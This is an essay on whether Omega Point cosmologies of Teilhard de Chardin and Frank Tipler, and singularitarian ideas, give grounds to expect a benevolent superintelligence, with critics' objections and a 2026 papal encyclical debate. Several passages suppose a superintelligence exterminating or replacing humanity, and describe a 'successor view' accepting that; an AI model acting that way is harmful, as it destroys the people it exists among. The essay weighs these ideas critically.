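# Omega Point cosmologies and cosmic purpose as grounds for expecting a benevolent superintelligence

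## The argument from cosmic evolution to a benevolent superintelligence

Some theologians, scientists and philosophers have held that the universe develops towards greater mind, and that greater mind brings greater goodness. If they are right, a machine far more intelligent than any human should be benevolent, because it would be the latest product of a process that already leads towards the good. "Benevolent" here means that the machine cares about the good of others, including existing humans, and acts on that care. A machine that provided well for distant future generations but let everyone now alive die would not count as benevolent.

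Cosmic teleology, the view that the universe as a whole develops towards an end or purpose, long predates computers. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, held that evolution leads from matter through life and thought to a final union of minds, which he named the Omega Point. Frank Tipler, an American mathematical physicist, used the same name for the final state of a collapsing universe, in which, he argued, the laws of physics require intelligence of godlike power. Other writers, including the biologist Julian Huxley, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the journalist Robert Wright, have described evolution as progress without relying on Christian doctrine or a particular account of how the universe ends.

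### Superintelligence, the singularity and the singularitarians

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes such a mind, roughly, as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so he can leave open whether the machine is conscious.

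The usual account of how a superintelligence might arise comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965, ten years after Teilhard's death. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats humans at every intellectual task will also beat them at designing machines. It can then build a successor better than itself, and the successor can do the same. Good called this an intelligence explosion. It requires each improvement to lead to another of at least comparable size. Chalmers takes seriously the possibility that a 10% gain would lead to only a 5% gain, that to a 2.5% gain, and so on, in which case intelligence would level off about a fifth above where it started.

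Speed might add to the effect. Chalmers quotes a calculation from 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on artificial intelligence and later one of the best-known people warning of its dangers. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

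2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

In theory, speed becomes infinite after four years, and mathematicians call a point where a quantity becomes infinite a singularity. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out a literal infinity, but he keeps the word "singularity" for Good's loop of machines designing better machines.

The technological singularity, as the term is used here, is a predicted period of very rapid change driven by smarter-than-human minds. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), brought the term into wide use. Vinge thought such minds might come from computers, from networks that "wake up", from close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil uses the word more loosely, for accelerating technological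 change in general. Tipler's theory relies on an unrelated meaning from physics, in which the final singularity is the end of space and time in a collapsing universe.

An intelligence explosion alone gives no reason to expect a good outcome. Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility and doubted that it was the most frightening. Chalmers lists both an end to poverty and an end to humanity among the possible consequences. Anyone who expects a good singularity needs another reason, and cosmic evolution is one candidate.

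Singularitarians wanted to act on the prospect of a singularity. According to *Singularitarianism*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, the writer Mark Plus coined the word and Yudkowsky then narrowed its meaning. In 1999 a restricted mailing list opened for people who hoped to reach the singularity "as fast as possible". Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, limited discussion to practical projects and excluded general debate about the future. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and who works to that end". The label now also covers people who mainly want to make the singularity go well, and Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understands the idea and has thought about what it means for their own life.

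Singularitarians did not have to believe in cosmic purpose. Yudkowsky wanted them to treat the singularity as a natural event that people bring about by technical means. They could privately believe it was humanity's inevitable destiny, as long as that belief did not influence the engineering.

### Trend and purpose

A process can have a direction without having a goal. In an interview with Web of Stories, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave the example of a piece of red-hot iron, which cools until it reaches the temperature of the room. The change runs one way to a predictable end point, and thermodynamics explains all of it. Mayr called such processes "teleomatic" and insisted that they have nothing to do with cosmic teleology. He called goal-directed processes "teleonomic".

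One way to distinguish a trend from a purpose is to interfere with the process. If someone opens a window in winter, a hot iron cooling in the room settles at a lower temperature, and nothing in the iron works to restore the original end point. A woman walking to the station who finds a street closed takes another, because she still wants to reach the station. A trend therefore supports a prediction only while the conditions behind it last, whereas a purpose gives some reason to expect the process to find a way around obstacles. This difference matters to the argument from cosmic evolution because a laboratory that builds a mind out of silicon drastically changes the conditions of evolution.

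Biological trends can arise without a purpose. Supporters of orthogenesis, a hypothesis popular around 1900, believed that organisms have an inner drive to evolve in a set direction. Biologists have since abandoned that hypothesis, but Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon have proposed that evolution tends towards complexity without any such drive. By complexity they mean variety among an organism's parts, which they expect to rise even without natural selection because copying errors accumulate and make the parts differ.

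Vinge's confidence about the singularity also did not rest on cosmic purpose. He wrote, "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," because he thought competition would drive it. Each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country that bans it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. This mechanism is fairly convincing, but it does not make kind machines more likely than unkind ones.

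### The four premises

Writers who hope for a good superintelligence on cosmic grounds seldom set out their reasoning in steps. Put in order, it needs four premises:

1. Cosmic or biological evolution tends towards greater complexity, mind or cooperation (the direction premise).
2. Machine superintelligence is the next step of that same process (the inheritance premise).
3. What the process tends towards is morally good (the value premise).
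4. The good outcome includes the humans who are alive beforehand (the inclusion premise).

The conclusion that a machine superintelligence will be benevolent follows only if the value premise covers the character of the minds that evolution produces as well as the state of the world. A world can go well for people even if its most powerful agent cares nothing for them, just as a town can prosper from a mine whose owner never thinks about the town. Versions of the argument in which evolution produces good minds meet this requirement, but those in which it produces only a good result fall slightly short of establishing benevolence.

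Without the direction premise, the past is no guide to what comes next. A fair coin that has landed heads six times is no more likely than before to land heads on the seventh toss. If the path from microbes to humans was a similar run of luck, it is no reason to expect a benevolent superintelligence to follow.

The inheritance premise is easy to overlook because a machine made by evolved creatures seems, in a loose sense, to be a product of evolution. Suppose cooperation has grown over the history of life because animals that live in groups and raise young do better when they help each other, and a bank now builds a superintelligent program to trade shares. The program has no group or young, and its goals come from the bank. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) contrasts artificial minds with space aliens. An alien from a social species might feel loyalty to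 its group or resent free-riders, while an artificial mind need not care about such things and could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island. But the break with evolution could also help. Vinge remarked that a creature built from scratch might be far more benign than one whose core goes back to "fang and talon". Without inheritance, the history of life is a poor guide to whether the machine's motives would be good or bad.

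Vinge also illustrates how the value premise can fail. He imagines a future of superhuman minds and dense networks, in which minds of roughly human ability survive as components. Some only process signals. Others are quite like people, but with a single-minded devotion to their task that would put them in a mental hospital today. Such a world has more intelligence and complexity than ours, and its parts cooperate more closely, so the direction and inheritance premises could both be true of it. It might still be horrible to live in. To rule it out, a defender of the argument has to explain why more mind is better, or include goodness in the definition of the trend and then show that such a trend exists.

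The inclusion premise is the one that concerns readers personally. Chalmers distinguishes how good the future is for a particular person and those she cares about from how good it is from a neutral standpoint. He writes that if nonhuman systems replaced humans entirely, this would plausibly be bad in the first sense but arguably good in the second, at least on the view that the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. In 2000, Yudkowsky described a "Shiva-Singularity", in which any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, himself included. He thought it might still be a goal for all humans to share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age. People who hold what can be called the successor view consider replacement a good outcome even if no humans survive. They can fully accept the first three premises without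 objecting to the death of everyone now living, but they cannot call that outcome benevolent in the sense used here.

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so moderate doubt about each leads to serious doubt about the whole. Someone who is 80% confident of the first premise, and 80% confident of each later one given those before it, should put the chance that all four hold at about 41% (0.8⁴). The chance that superintelligence will be benevolent might be higher, because engineers could succeed in giving a machine good values even if some of the premises are false. Chalmers discusses several ways they might try.

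### Cosmic purpose and moral reasoning

People often conflate the argument from cosmic evolution with another argument for expecting a benevolent superintelligence. On this second view, any sufficiently rational mind discovers what is right and does it. Chalmers traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If rationality grows with intelligence, an intelligence explosion should also bring a morality explosion. David Hume, by contrast, held that a mind could want anything, however intelligent and rational it was.

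Chalmers leans towards Hume, without certainty, and points out that the Kantian hope could fail if intelligence doesn't require rationality. Kant's "rationality" might already include morality, so a machine could be brilliant at solving problems without being rational in his sense. A writer for Oxford University Press (2015) adds that any such convergence would apply only to agents with conscious goals, plans and values. On this view, a narrow machine could have none of these and still be superintelligent in practice, in the sense of getting its way with the world.

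The cosmic argument, which concerns where the universe is heading, is independent of the Kantian claim, which concerns reasoning. Suppose a superintelligence arose by accident in a universe with no tendency towards life or mind. A Kantian would still expect it to be good, provided it reasoned well enough, but the cosmic argument would give no reason to expect this. Conversely, someone could believe that reasoning never makes anyone kind and still expect kind minds in the long run, because evolution rewards cooperation or because, as Teilhard believed, love draws minds together.

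Yudkowsky's *Principles* come close to a real example of the first combination. He recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and still thought it was probably true, but he no longer claimed to know whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human. He linked superintelligence to ethics through intelligence itself, which he called "the essence of morality". He also set destiny aside as a different kind of idea from the natural event he was working to bring about.

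Different facts also count against each view. A brilliant, lucid and unrepentant murderer is a problem for the Kantian, who has to find a flaw in his reasoning, but not for someone who claims only that cooperation wins over millions of years. A long stretch of history in which cooperation declined would count more against that claim.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could be superb at prediction and planning yet have no goal except calculating more digits of pi. The thesis directly contradicts the idea that intelligence alone makes a mind moral. It bears less directly on cosmic purpose because it concerns which minds are possible. A follower of Teilhard or Tipler can accept that cruel or indifferent superintelligences are possible but deny that the universe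 will ever produce one.

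## Teilhard de Chardin: evolution towards a union of minds in love

Teilhard de Chardin (1955) gives the fullest religious version of the argument from cosmic evolution in *The Phenomenon of Man*. He wrote the book in China, where he worked as a geologist for most of twenty years after his religious superiors barred him from teaching in France over his lectures on original sin. They never let him publish it, but a priest needed permission only for work that appeared in his lifetime. He left his papers to a friend, and the book came out in the year of his death.

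Teilhard asks readers to take the book "purely and simply as a scientific treatise". He says he is looking only for a rule for the order in which matter, life and thought appeared, and that he leaves deeper causes to philosophers and theologians. But in the last chapters he goes well beyond such a rule and describes a centre that draws the whole universe towards itself.

### From matter to thought

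Teilhard starts from the fact that humans are conscious. He holds that nothing can appear at a late stage of evolution that did not exist earlier in some obscure form, so the matter that produced humans was never wholly unconscious. In his view, everything has a "without", which physics studies, and a "within", an inner side that in an atom only very faintly resembles human awareness. Philosophers call the view that mind is present throughout nature panpsychism.

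Some physical properties fit the rule. According to relativity, a moving car is slightly harder to accelerate than a parked one, but nobody notices because the effect becomes large only near the speed of light. Consciousness could likewise be everywhere but noticeable only in brains. Other properties, such as a clock's ability to tell the time, don't fit. The separate cogs don't have a faint version of that ability, because it comes entirely from how the clockmaker arranged them. If consciousness is like timekeeping, atoms need no inner life and the first step of the argument fails. Philosophers still disagree about which comparison is better.

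To explain what drives the within towards fuller consciousness, Teilhard proposes that all energy is fundamentally psychic and has two components in each thing. Tangential energy links a thing with others of the same degree of complexity, and roughly corresponds to energy as physicists understand it. Radial energy draws the thing towards greater complexity and a more unified inner centre. He wanted the two to depend on each other without one converting into the other at a fixed rate. He observes that a person has to eat to think, but that one slice of bread can fuel many different thoughts. He offers no way to measure radial energy.

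From this he derives the principle that the more complex and centred the organisation of matter, the more developed its consciousness. Readers usually call this the law of complexity and consciousness. Both increase from particles through atoms, molecules and cells to animals with brains. Centring matters as much as the number of parts. A sand dune has far more grains than a worm has cells, but the grains do not act together as one thing. Among animals, Teilhard uses the nervous system as his measure, and he considers its growth proof that evolution has a direction.

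Teilhard thinks this rise has passed critical points, much as water gets steadily hotter until a little more heat turns it to steam. At one of them, large molecules gave way to living cells. At another, an ape-like ancestor acquired reflection, which is consciousness turned back on itself, though its body hardly changed. Humans know things, as animals do, but they also know that they know them. Teilhard can therefore say that humans continue the evolution of animals and yet differ from them in kind.

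### Why minds should converge

Teilhard believed that reflective beings, by sharing their thoughts, were forming a new layer around the Earth, on top of the layer of living things. In 1925 he named it the noosphere, a word that the Soviet geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky also used and that Robert Wright took up much later. Julian Huxley, who wrote the introduction to the English edition of the book, noticed that the word could refer either to thinking people and the relations between them or to the ideas among which they live. Teilhard's later steps require the first meaning, because a stock of ideas does not become conscious by growing.

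Most successful groups of animals have branched into many species. Huxley gives about 8,500 species of birds and over half a million of insects, but migration and intermarriage have kept humans a single species. Human cultures also drifted apart, but travel and communication are now reconnecting them. Teilhard put great weight on the Earth being a sphere, because people and ideas spreading across it run into each other, whereas on an endless plain they could go on spreading out more and more thinly. In 1952 he compared the noosphere to a cyclotron, which gives particles enormous energies by bending their paths round and round.

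Teilhard therefore rejected the common opinion that evolution ended with the human body. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, he argued that it was entering a new phase, in which humanity unites into a planet-wide whole. This is his version of the direction premise, which he bases on pressure as well as on the past record.

Pressure alone does not determine how people treat each other. Two villages that grow until their fields meet may set up a joint market or go to war over the boundary. So the Earth's roundness is a good reason to expect more contact between minds, but a much weaker reason to expect unity.

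### Omega, persons and love

Teilhard argued that if complexity brings consciousness, and humanity is organising itself into something more complex than any one person, then humanity as a whole should reach a higher consciousness. He expected all minds to join around a common centre at the Omega Point, or Omega, and become "a sort of super-consciousness".

Teilhard argued that this union would preserve individual people, on the principle that "union differentiates". The cells of a body become more specialised as the body becomes more integrated, and he said the same of people in a society. In Omega, each consciousness would become more itself, and more distinct from the others, as it came closer to them. Huxley was not wholly convinced, and thought that Teilhard sometimes seemed to want individual variety to merge into the new unity.

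Bodies are a worrying example, though. A liver cell is distinct from a nerve cell, but it has lost most of a free-living cell's abilities, and the body kills it when it is no longer useful. The specialised minds that Vinge imagined as components of superhuman ones would also satisfy the principle. A union can therefore differentiate its parts without being good for them.

Teilhard answers that it depends on how the parts unite. When a state forces people together, he argues, they touch only at their surfaces and become like ants in an anthill. He had the mass political movements of the 1930s in mind, although he also wondered whether totalitarianism, monstrous as it was, might be a distortion of something magnificent. Love, in his view, joins people by what is deepest in them. He says two lovers possess themselves most fully when they say they are lost in each other, and he concludes that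 only love can produce a union that completes its members. He even finds a rudiment of love in the affinity of atoms, since by his rule human love could not have come from nothing.

This is the most attractive part of the system. It gives the value premise content, because the end of evolution is good because of how its members are related, not just because it contains a lot of intelligence. It also makes the prediction much harder to support. Brains grew because they helped animals survive, and we can trace that growth in fossil skulls, but nobody can trace a comparable growth of love between strangers that way. Someone who accepts that union without love would be a disaster has as much reason to fear convergence as to hope for it.

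Teilhard also concludes that Omega must already exist. He argues that people cannot love an anonymous collective, so the centre that unites them has to be personal. In his view, a centre that was merely possible or still to come also could not attract them strongly enough. He adds that the Earth will one day become uninhabitable. If Omega depended on the Earth, everything evolution had achieved would then vanish, and thinking beings who knew this would lose the will to go on. He therefore places Omega outside the process that leads to it, and in the epilogue he connects it with the God of Christianity.

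Neither argument shows that such a centre is real. Something that does not yet exist can move people a great deal, as it did the medieval masons who spent their working lives on cathedrals that would not be finished for a century. Teilhard could reply that the masons worked out of love for a God they believed was already there, but their belief was enough to move them whether or not it was true. The argument from death shows at most that people need to hope for permanence, and that need does not mean that anything permanent exists.

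### Two possible endings

Teilhard is confident that humanity will not die out early. He admits that cosmic or biological disasters could destroy it in theory, but says there are higher reasons for being sure that they will not happen. He argues that humanity is irreplaceable because evolution on Earth has produced thought only once, and that the universe would make no sense if it produced thought and thought then failed. Humanity must therefore reach its goal "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly". He means that no mechanism forces this result, since people act freely and evolution works by trial and error, but that the large numbers involved make it certain anyway.

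People worried about human extinction would welcome Teilhard's conclusion, but it relies on the assumption that the universe has to make sense by human standards, which sceptics about cosmic purpose deny.

Teilhard is far less confident about what the end will be like. In the last pages before the epilogue, he describes two possibilities. In one, science conquers disease and hunger, hatred fades, and the final convergence takes place in peace. He says that people should work towards this ending in any case. In the other, evil keeps growing beside good and reaches its own peak at the end, in some new form. "There are no summits without abysses," he writes. The more closely minds come together, the more power they have, and they might still use it against each other. The noosphere would then split, just as it reached unity, between those who accept Omega and those who refuse it, and love would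 complete only those who accept it. He remarks that this second ending fits traditional Christian prophecy better. In *The End of the World*, he had described a similar "profound schism" between people who want to master the world still further and people who want to be absorbed with it into God.

An appendix to the book explains why he expected evil at every stage. A universe that advances by trial and error will produce failures along with successes, as well as decay, loneliness and the pain of growth. He leaves open whether the world contains more evil than this would explain.

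Teilhard promises that the process will reach an end, but not that the end will be good for everybody. He is more generous than most people who write about the far future in that he includes the dead. He believed that their souls carry their consciousness into Omega one by one, so people who die long before the end can still share in it. On the successor view, by contrast, later minds may simply replace earlier ones. But people are free to refuse Omega, and those who accept leave the physical world altogether. The inclusion premise therefore holds in his system only for the willing, and Teilhard offers no assurance that anyone will go on living an ordinary life on Earth.

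### Computing machines

The first electronic computers delighted Teilhard. In "The Formation of the Noosphere", an essay from January 1947, he described them, along with radio and television, as parts of a nervous system that humanity was building for itself. He expected computers to relieve brains of tedious work and to transform research by making thought faster. He believed that machines free human thinking and also help join separate thinkers into a whole. Later transhumanists understandably treated such passages as prophetic.

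In that essay the machine serves human minds. Teilhard does not present it as a new thinker that will replace them, and he does not attribute goodness to it. Because he considers tools a continuation of biological evolution, he comes close to an inheritance premise, as described in the previous section, for technology, but he does not extend it to a separate machine intelligence.

Teilhard's law could be extended to computers, since he holds that sufficiently complex and centred matter is conscious and does not require that matter to be biological. Whether a computer would qualify depends on whether it has a true centre or is only an aggregate, like a sand dune, and he gives no practical test for this. Even if it did qualify, consciousness would not make it loving. On Teilhard's account, humans have been fully reflective for their entire existence, and some of them may still refuse Omega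 at the end. A superintelligence could refuse as well, with far more power to do harm. He attributes the goodness of the final state to a God who already exists, and no evolved mind has that goodness automatically, however intelligent it is.

### The scientists' objections

The best-known attack is *The Phenomenon of Man* (1961), a review of the book of the same name by the British biologist Peter Medawar, who had won a Nobel Prize the year before. Medawar called most of the book nonsense. He complained that Teilhard uses words such as "energy", "tension" and "force" as metaphors but wants them to keep the authority of their scientific meanings. Teilhard usually treats consciousness as a form of energy, but elsewhere he calls it a dimension or gives it mass. He also describes the first cells as already "infinitely complex", which Medawar said seems to leave little room for improvement. If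 radial energy is not energy in the physicist's sense, physics gives no reason to expect it to keep pushing evolution forwards.

Medawar also thought that Teilhard chose his evidence selectively. He joked that evolution leads to bigger brains in every line except those in which it does not. Teilhard leaves out plants because they have no nervous systems, is evasive about insects, and concentrates on primates. This seriously weakens the direction premise. If we measured evolution by flying speed, it would seem to have been heading towards the swift. To justify measuring it by brains instead, Teilhard needs an independent reason to think that evolution is directed towards consciousness. He takes that reason from the within, which the fossils were supposed to help establish.

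Medawar granted that the idea of radial energy had some merit. A fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium, and engineers had learned to measure information fairly precisely, so it was reasonable to say that evolution often increases the information in living things. But he did not accept that more information means more consciousness. A telephone directory, for example, contains a lot of information but is not conscious.

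Morowitz, Schmitz-Moormann and Salmon, writing in the journal *Zygon*, later defended the two energies on similar ground. They acknowledge that Teilhard was never truly satisfied with his own solution. Their argument uses Gibbs free energy, a quantity that chemists use to work out which changes can happen by themselves at a steady temperature and pressure:

G = H − TS.

Here H is the enthalpy, roughly the heat content, T is the absolute temperature and S is the entropy, a measure of disorder. In information theory, entropy also measures how much information about the exact arrangement of a system's molecules is missing when someone knows only its overall state. The three conclude that free energy has a component to do with heat and a "noetic" one, to do with knowledge, and that this validates Teilhard's intuition. The formula shows that physics can treat energy and arrangement together, but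 having both terms is not evidence of developing consciousness, since the Gibbs free energy of a glass of melting ice has them too. Medawar had already granted the link with information, so the defence doesn't answer his main objection.

A related quarrel concerned the second law of thermodynamics, which says that disorder cannot decrease in an isolated system. Huxley described the evolution of life as running counter to that law, and Medawar thought him confused. The Earth is not isolated, because it receives sunlight and gives off heat, so living things can become more orderly as long as disorder increases by more elsewhere. Huxley mentioned the Sun's energy himself, so he may only have chosen his words badly. If ordinary physics permits the growth of order, radial energy is not needed to make it possible.

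Medawar briefly makes the objection most relevant to hopes about machines, that Huxley and Teilhard were wrong to regard cultural change as a continuation of genetic evolution past a critical point. Genes change through mutation and selection, while people teach each other things on purpose, so a trend in genes need not carry over into culture. If he is right, the inheritance premise is already doubtful at the step from genes to culture, and the trend is even less likely to carry over into a computer program.

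George Gaylord Simpson was harder to dismiss as a hostile outsider, because he was a leading palaeontologist and knew Teilhard personally. He reviewed the book for *Scientific American* in 1960 and returned to it in *This View of Life* (1964). He considered Teilhard a Christian mystic first and a scientist second. He objected to Teilhard's drawing his main conclusions from religious premises and then presenting them as science, but not to the mysticism itself. Teilhard openly defended the word "orthogenesis", the old name for evolution in a set direction, when most biologists had given it up. Simpson's work on fossil horses had helped to discredit the idea by showing that horses evolved along many branches, rather than in the straight line from small to large that earlier textbooks drew.

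Teilhard's way of judging ideas supports Simpson's complaint. In *The Position of Man in Nature and the Significance of Human Socialization*, he adopted the principle that greater coherence is an infallible sign of greater truth. A theory that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, but a more coherent account isn't always a truer one. A well-plotted detective novel, for example, is more coherent than most police files. Teilhard's system is impressively coherent, and his principle allowed him to count that as confirmation without asking what observation would show the system to be false.

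Teilhard still had able defenders among biologists. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, a founder of modern evolutionary theory and a Christian, rejected orthogenesis but admired Teilhard's description of evolution as "groping", which he thought captured natural selection well. Medawar also conceded that Teilhard accepted a large role for trial and error. On this reading, Teilhard offers a religious interpretation of a process that biologists explain in the usual way. This position is much easier to defend, and it gives up the claim that science predicts Omega.

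Huxley had taken a different view in 1958, before either review appeared. He praised the book's sweep and naturalistic approach, and suggested that complexity might be a precondition of mind and not its cause. But he could not accept Teilhard's reconciliation of evolution with the supernatural parts of Christianity. Medawar replied that this reconciliation is what the book is about. He had a point, because without a God who already exists, nothing in Teilhard's system ensures that converging minds will love each other. That leaves only Huxley's own humanism, in which people have to bring about a good future themselves.

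The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was more sympathetic than Medawar. In his 1960 review, excerpted in *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), he found many passages of the book luminous but distrusted its easy success. He observed that people with opposite views could read it with equal enthusiasm because it was so vague on the decisive issues. This vagueness probably helps explain how Catholics, secular humanists and technology enthusiasts have all been able to claim Teilhard.

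### Pope Leo XIV and Ilia Delio

Catholics have disagreed about Teilhard for decades. In 1962 the Vatican's doctrinal office warned that his works contained ambiguities and serious errors. In March 2025 Pope Francis called his attempt at dialogue with the sciences "partial and unfinished, but daring and inspiring". The disagreement extended to artificial intelligence with the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching on safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers' rights.

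The Franciscan sister and theologian Ilia Delio criticised Pope Leo's encyclical from Teilhard's point of view in a column of 8 June 2026, *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*. *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, from the Center for Christogenesis, gives her case at greater length. She agrees with much of what Leo says. He denies that technology is neutral, worries that workers will be displaced, and sees that people are turning to AI for advice, companionship and even love. He also denies that a hybrid of human and machine would be a new stage of evolution, and defends human limits as the condition in which people learn to love. Delio thinks he is right that love grows through weakness, but wrong to treat human limits as a boundary that nobody may cross.

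Her main objection is to the verb "remain". As she reads the encyclical, it tells people to remain human, and so assumes that God has given them a finished nature they must guard. Teilhard, she says, offers the verb "become". Humans exist because an earlier form of life surpassed itself, and technology is part of the medium in which they are still developing. This difference rests on a disagreement about God. In her view, Leo's God acts on people from outside, while Teilhard's works from within evolution and gives it direction. She suggests that people who have learned to look for God only outside themselves are now projecting the divine onto machines.

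The verb "remain" does not by itself rule out development. A violinist can remain a violinist for fifty years and never stop developing, and a person might remain human in the same way. William Eidle, one of Delio's readers, admired her essay but pointed out that parts of the encyclical almost anticipate Teilhard. He cited paragraph 233, where Leo says that people "are called to cooperate in the work of creation". This suggests that Leo believes creation is still going on, and so is not simply defending humanity as a finished product.

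Delio and Leo differ more sharply over whether people should fear the next stage. Delio writes that to fear the threshold "is to fear where Christ is already drawing us". Yet she also says, correctly, that Teilhard knew convergence could end in totalitarianism and thought that avoiding this required "amorization", the kindling of love between people. If both outcomes are possible, some thresholds are worth fearing, and people have to judge each one before they cross it. Delio proposes asking whether a development leads towards greater love or only towards greater complexity. This is a good question, but she offers no method for answering it about a new technology, and Leo's caution seems reasonable while the answer is unknown.

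She does not share the hope that a superintelligence would be good because evolution produced it. She agrees with Leo that no machine can counterfeit genuine community. She also insists that Teilhard's Omega Point is not a technological singularity and does not involve a "techno sapiens" that replaces biological humanity.

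## Tipler's physics of endless life in a collapsing universe, and how it fared against observation

Teilhard expected the Earth to become uninhabitable one day, and he placed Omega outside the physical world. In his 1979 paper "Time Without End", the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could last for ever within a physical universe that expands and cools without limit.

Cold helps a thrifty thinker. Permanently storing one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, takes a minimum amount of energy that is proportional to the temperature, so thinking gets cheaper as the universe cools. Suppose each thought costs half as much as the one before, and the first costs one unit of energy. An endless series of thoughts then costs

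1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 units.

A finite store of energy could pay for infinitely many thoughts, as long as life spent it slowly enough.

Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman disputed this in 2000. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), they argued that any sophisticated mind has to erase information, which takes energy, so no finite system can carry out infinitely many computations with a finite supply of energy. Tipler worried instead about communication, a problem Dyson himself had raised. A civilisation in such a universe has to spread over ever larger distances, and the expansion of space stretches and weakens its signals. Keeping its parts in touch would eventually take more energy than it has.

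Tipler told the science journalist John Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that Dyson's paper had prompted him to ask the same question about a universe that stops expanding and collapses. He argued that life can go on for ever only in such a universe, even though it seems a much worse place to live because it gets hotter without limit and lasts only a finite time.

In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), Tipler and the British cosmologist John Barrow proposed the final anthropic principle, which holds that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and, once it has arisen, will never die out. Ordinary anthropic reasoning makes the more modest point that observers can only find themselves in a universe that allows observers. That is true, but it concerns the past, just as a burning candle shows that a room has had oxygen until now but not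 that the oxygen will last. Martin Gardner, a well-known critic of pseudoscience, renamed the idea the "completely ridiculous anthropic principle", or CRAP. Bostrom later called the principle pure speculation, but thought Tipler's theory was an interesting hypothesis in its own right.

### What it means to last for ever

To apply physics to the future of life, Tipler needed a definition of life that does not mention cells. In *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, Tipler (1989) defines a living being as anything that carries information which natural selection preserves, and a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, meaning roughly that it can converse as well as a human. In his 1994 book, he accepted that cars are alive under his definition of life, since they reproduce in factories with human help and compete for buyers.

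Readers can reject the definition and still follow the argument. Tipler compares information processing to food. People can't love, worship or listen to music for long without eating, even though eating is not the most important thing they do. Similarly, nobody can think in a place where physics makes information processing impossible.

He then says that life lasts for ever if it meets three conditions:

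1. Information processing continues along at least one path through space and time, all the way to the end of time.
2. The total amount of information processed between now and then is infinite, counting only places that can send their results to that path.
3. The amount of information in storage grows without limit as the end approaches.

The second condition measures the length of a life by the number of thoughts in it, not by clock time. Tipler holds that a person who thinks ten times as much as the average person lives, in a basic sense, ten times as long. If so, a universe that ends on a definite date could still contain an endless life. The third condition rules out repetition. A combination lock with three dials has only 1,000 settings, so anyone who keeps turning it for ever must repeat them. A mind with a fixed memory would likewise run out of new thoughts.

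Tipler used this point against the cosmologist Andrei Linde, who had suggested that life might survive for ever by moving from dying regions of the universe into newly formed ones. Tipler replied that physics limits how much information each region can hold, so life would eventually start to repeat itself.

By Tipler's definition of life, a computer is as alive as a cat, so he gets a form of the inheritance premise without further argument. But calling a machine alive does not give it an animal's motives, and none of the three conditions requires the surviving minds to be kind or to include humans.

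### A universe that ends in a single point

Tipler's model begins with a closed universe, which has a finite volume but no edge. The surface of a balloon is a two-dimensional example, because an ant walking straight ahead on it never reaches an edge and eventually returns to where it started. If a closed universe contains only ordinary matter and radiation, gravity will eventually stop the expansion and pull everything back together. The collapse ends in the final singularity, where density and temperature become infinite.

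Tipler's project fails if the universe collapses equally fast in all directions, because light cannot travel far enough before the end. A ray of light has time to go round the universe only once in its entire history if matter supplies most of the gravity, and only halfway if radiation does. As the end approaches, each place therefore loses contact with other places, even close ones. An event horizon separates the events whose signals can reach an observer from those whose signals never will. A mind that stretched across such a boundary would stop functioning as a single mind, much as a person would if the two halves of the brain could no longer communicate.

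The mathematician Roger Penrose found a precise way to describe the end of time. In his description, two objects that survive to the end reach the same point on the boundary of time if exactly the same events can send signals to both. If the universe collapses evenly, objects in different places end at different points. But if every part of the universe can keep exchanging signals with every other part until the end, there are no event horizons, and all histories end at a single point, which Tipler calls the Omega Point.

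Tipler took the name "Omega Point" from Teilhard. In 1989 he said that the connection went beyond the name, because all accounts of an evolving God must share certain features. But he traced the research itself to atheistic scientific materialism, beginning with the Marxist scientist John Bernal. Teilhard's documented contribution is the name and a theological comparison, and Tipler's physics does not use Teilhard's radial energy or his law of complexity and consciousness.

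Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, explains how a universe might avoid event horizons. The mathematician Abraham Taub had found solutions of Einstein's equations in which a closed universe collapses in one direction while keeping its size in the other two. Light can go round such a universe infinitely many times in the shrinking direction, but event horizons remain in the other directions. The physicist Charles Misner imagined a universe that flattens in each of the three directions in turn, over and over. Such a universe has to shrink by a factor of about 70 for light to go round once in one direction, and by 70 × 70 × 70, or about 340,000, for light to go round once in all three.

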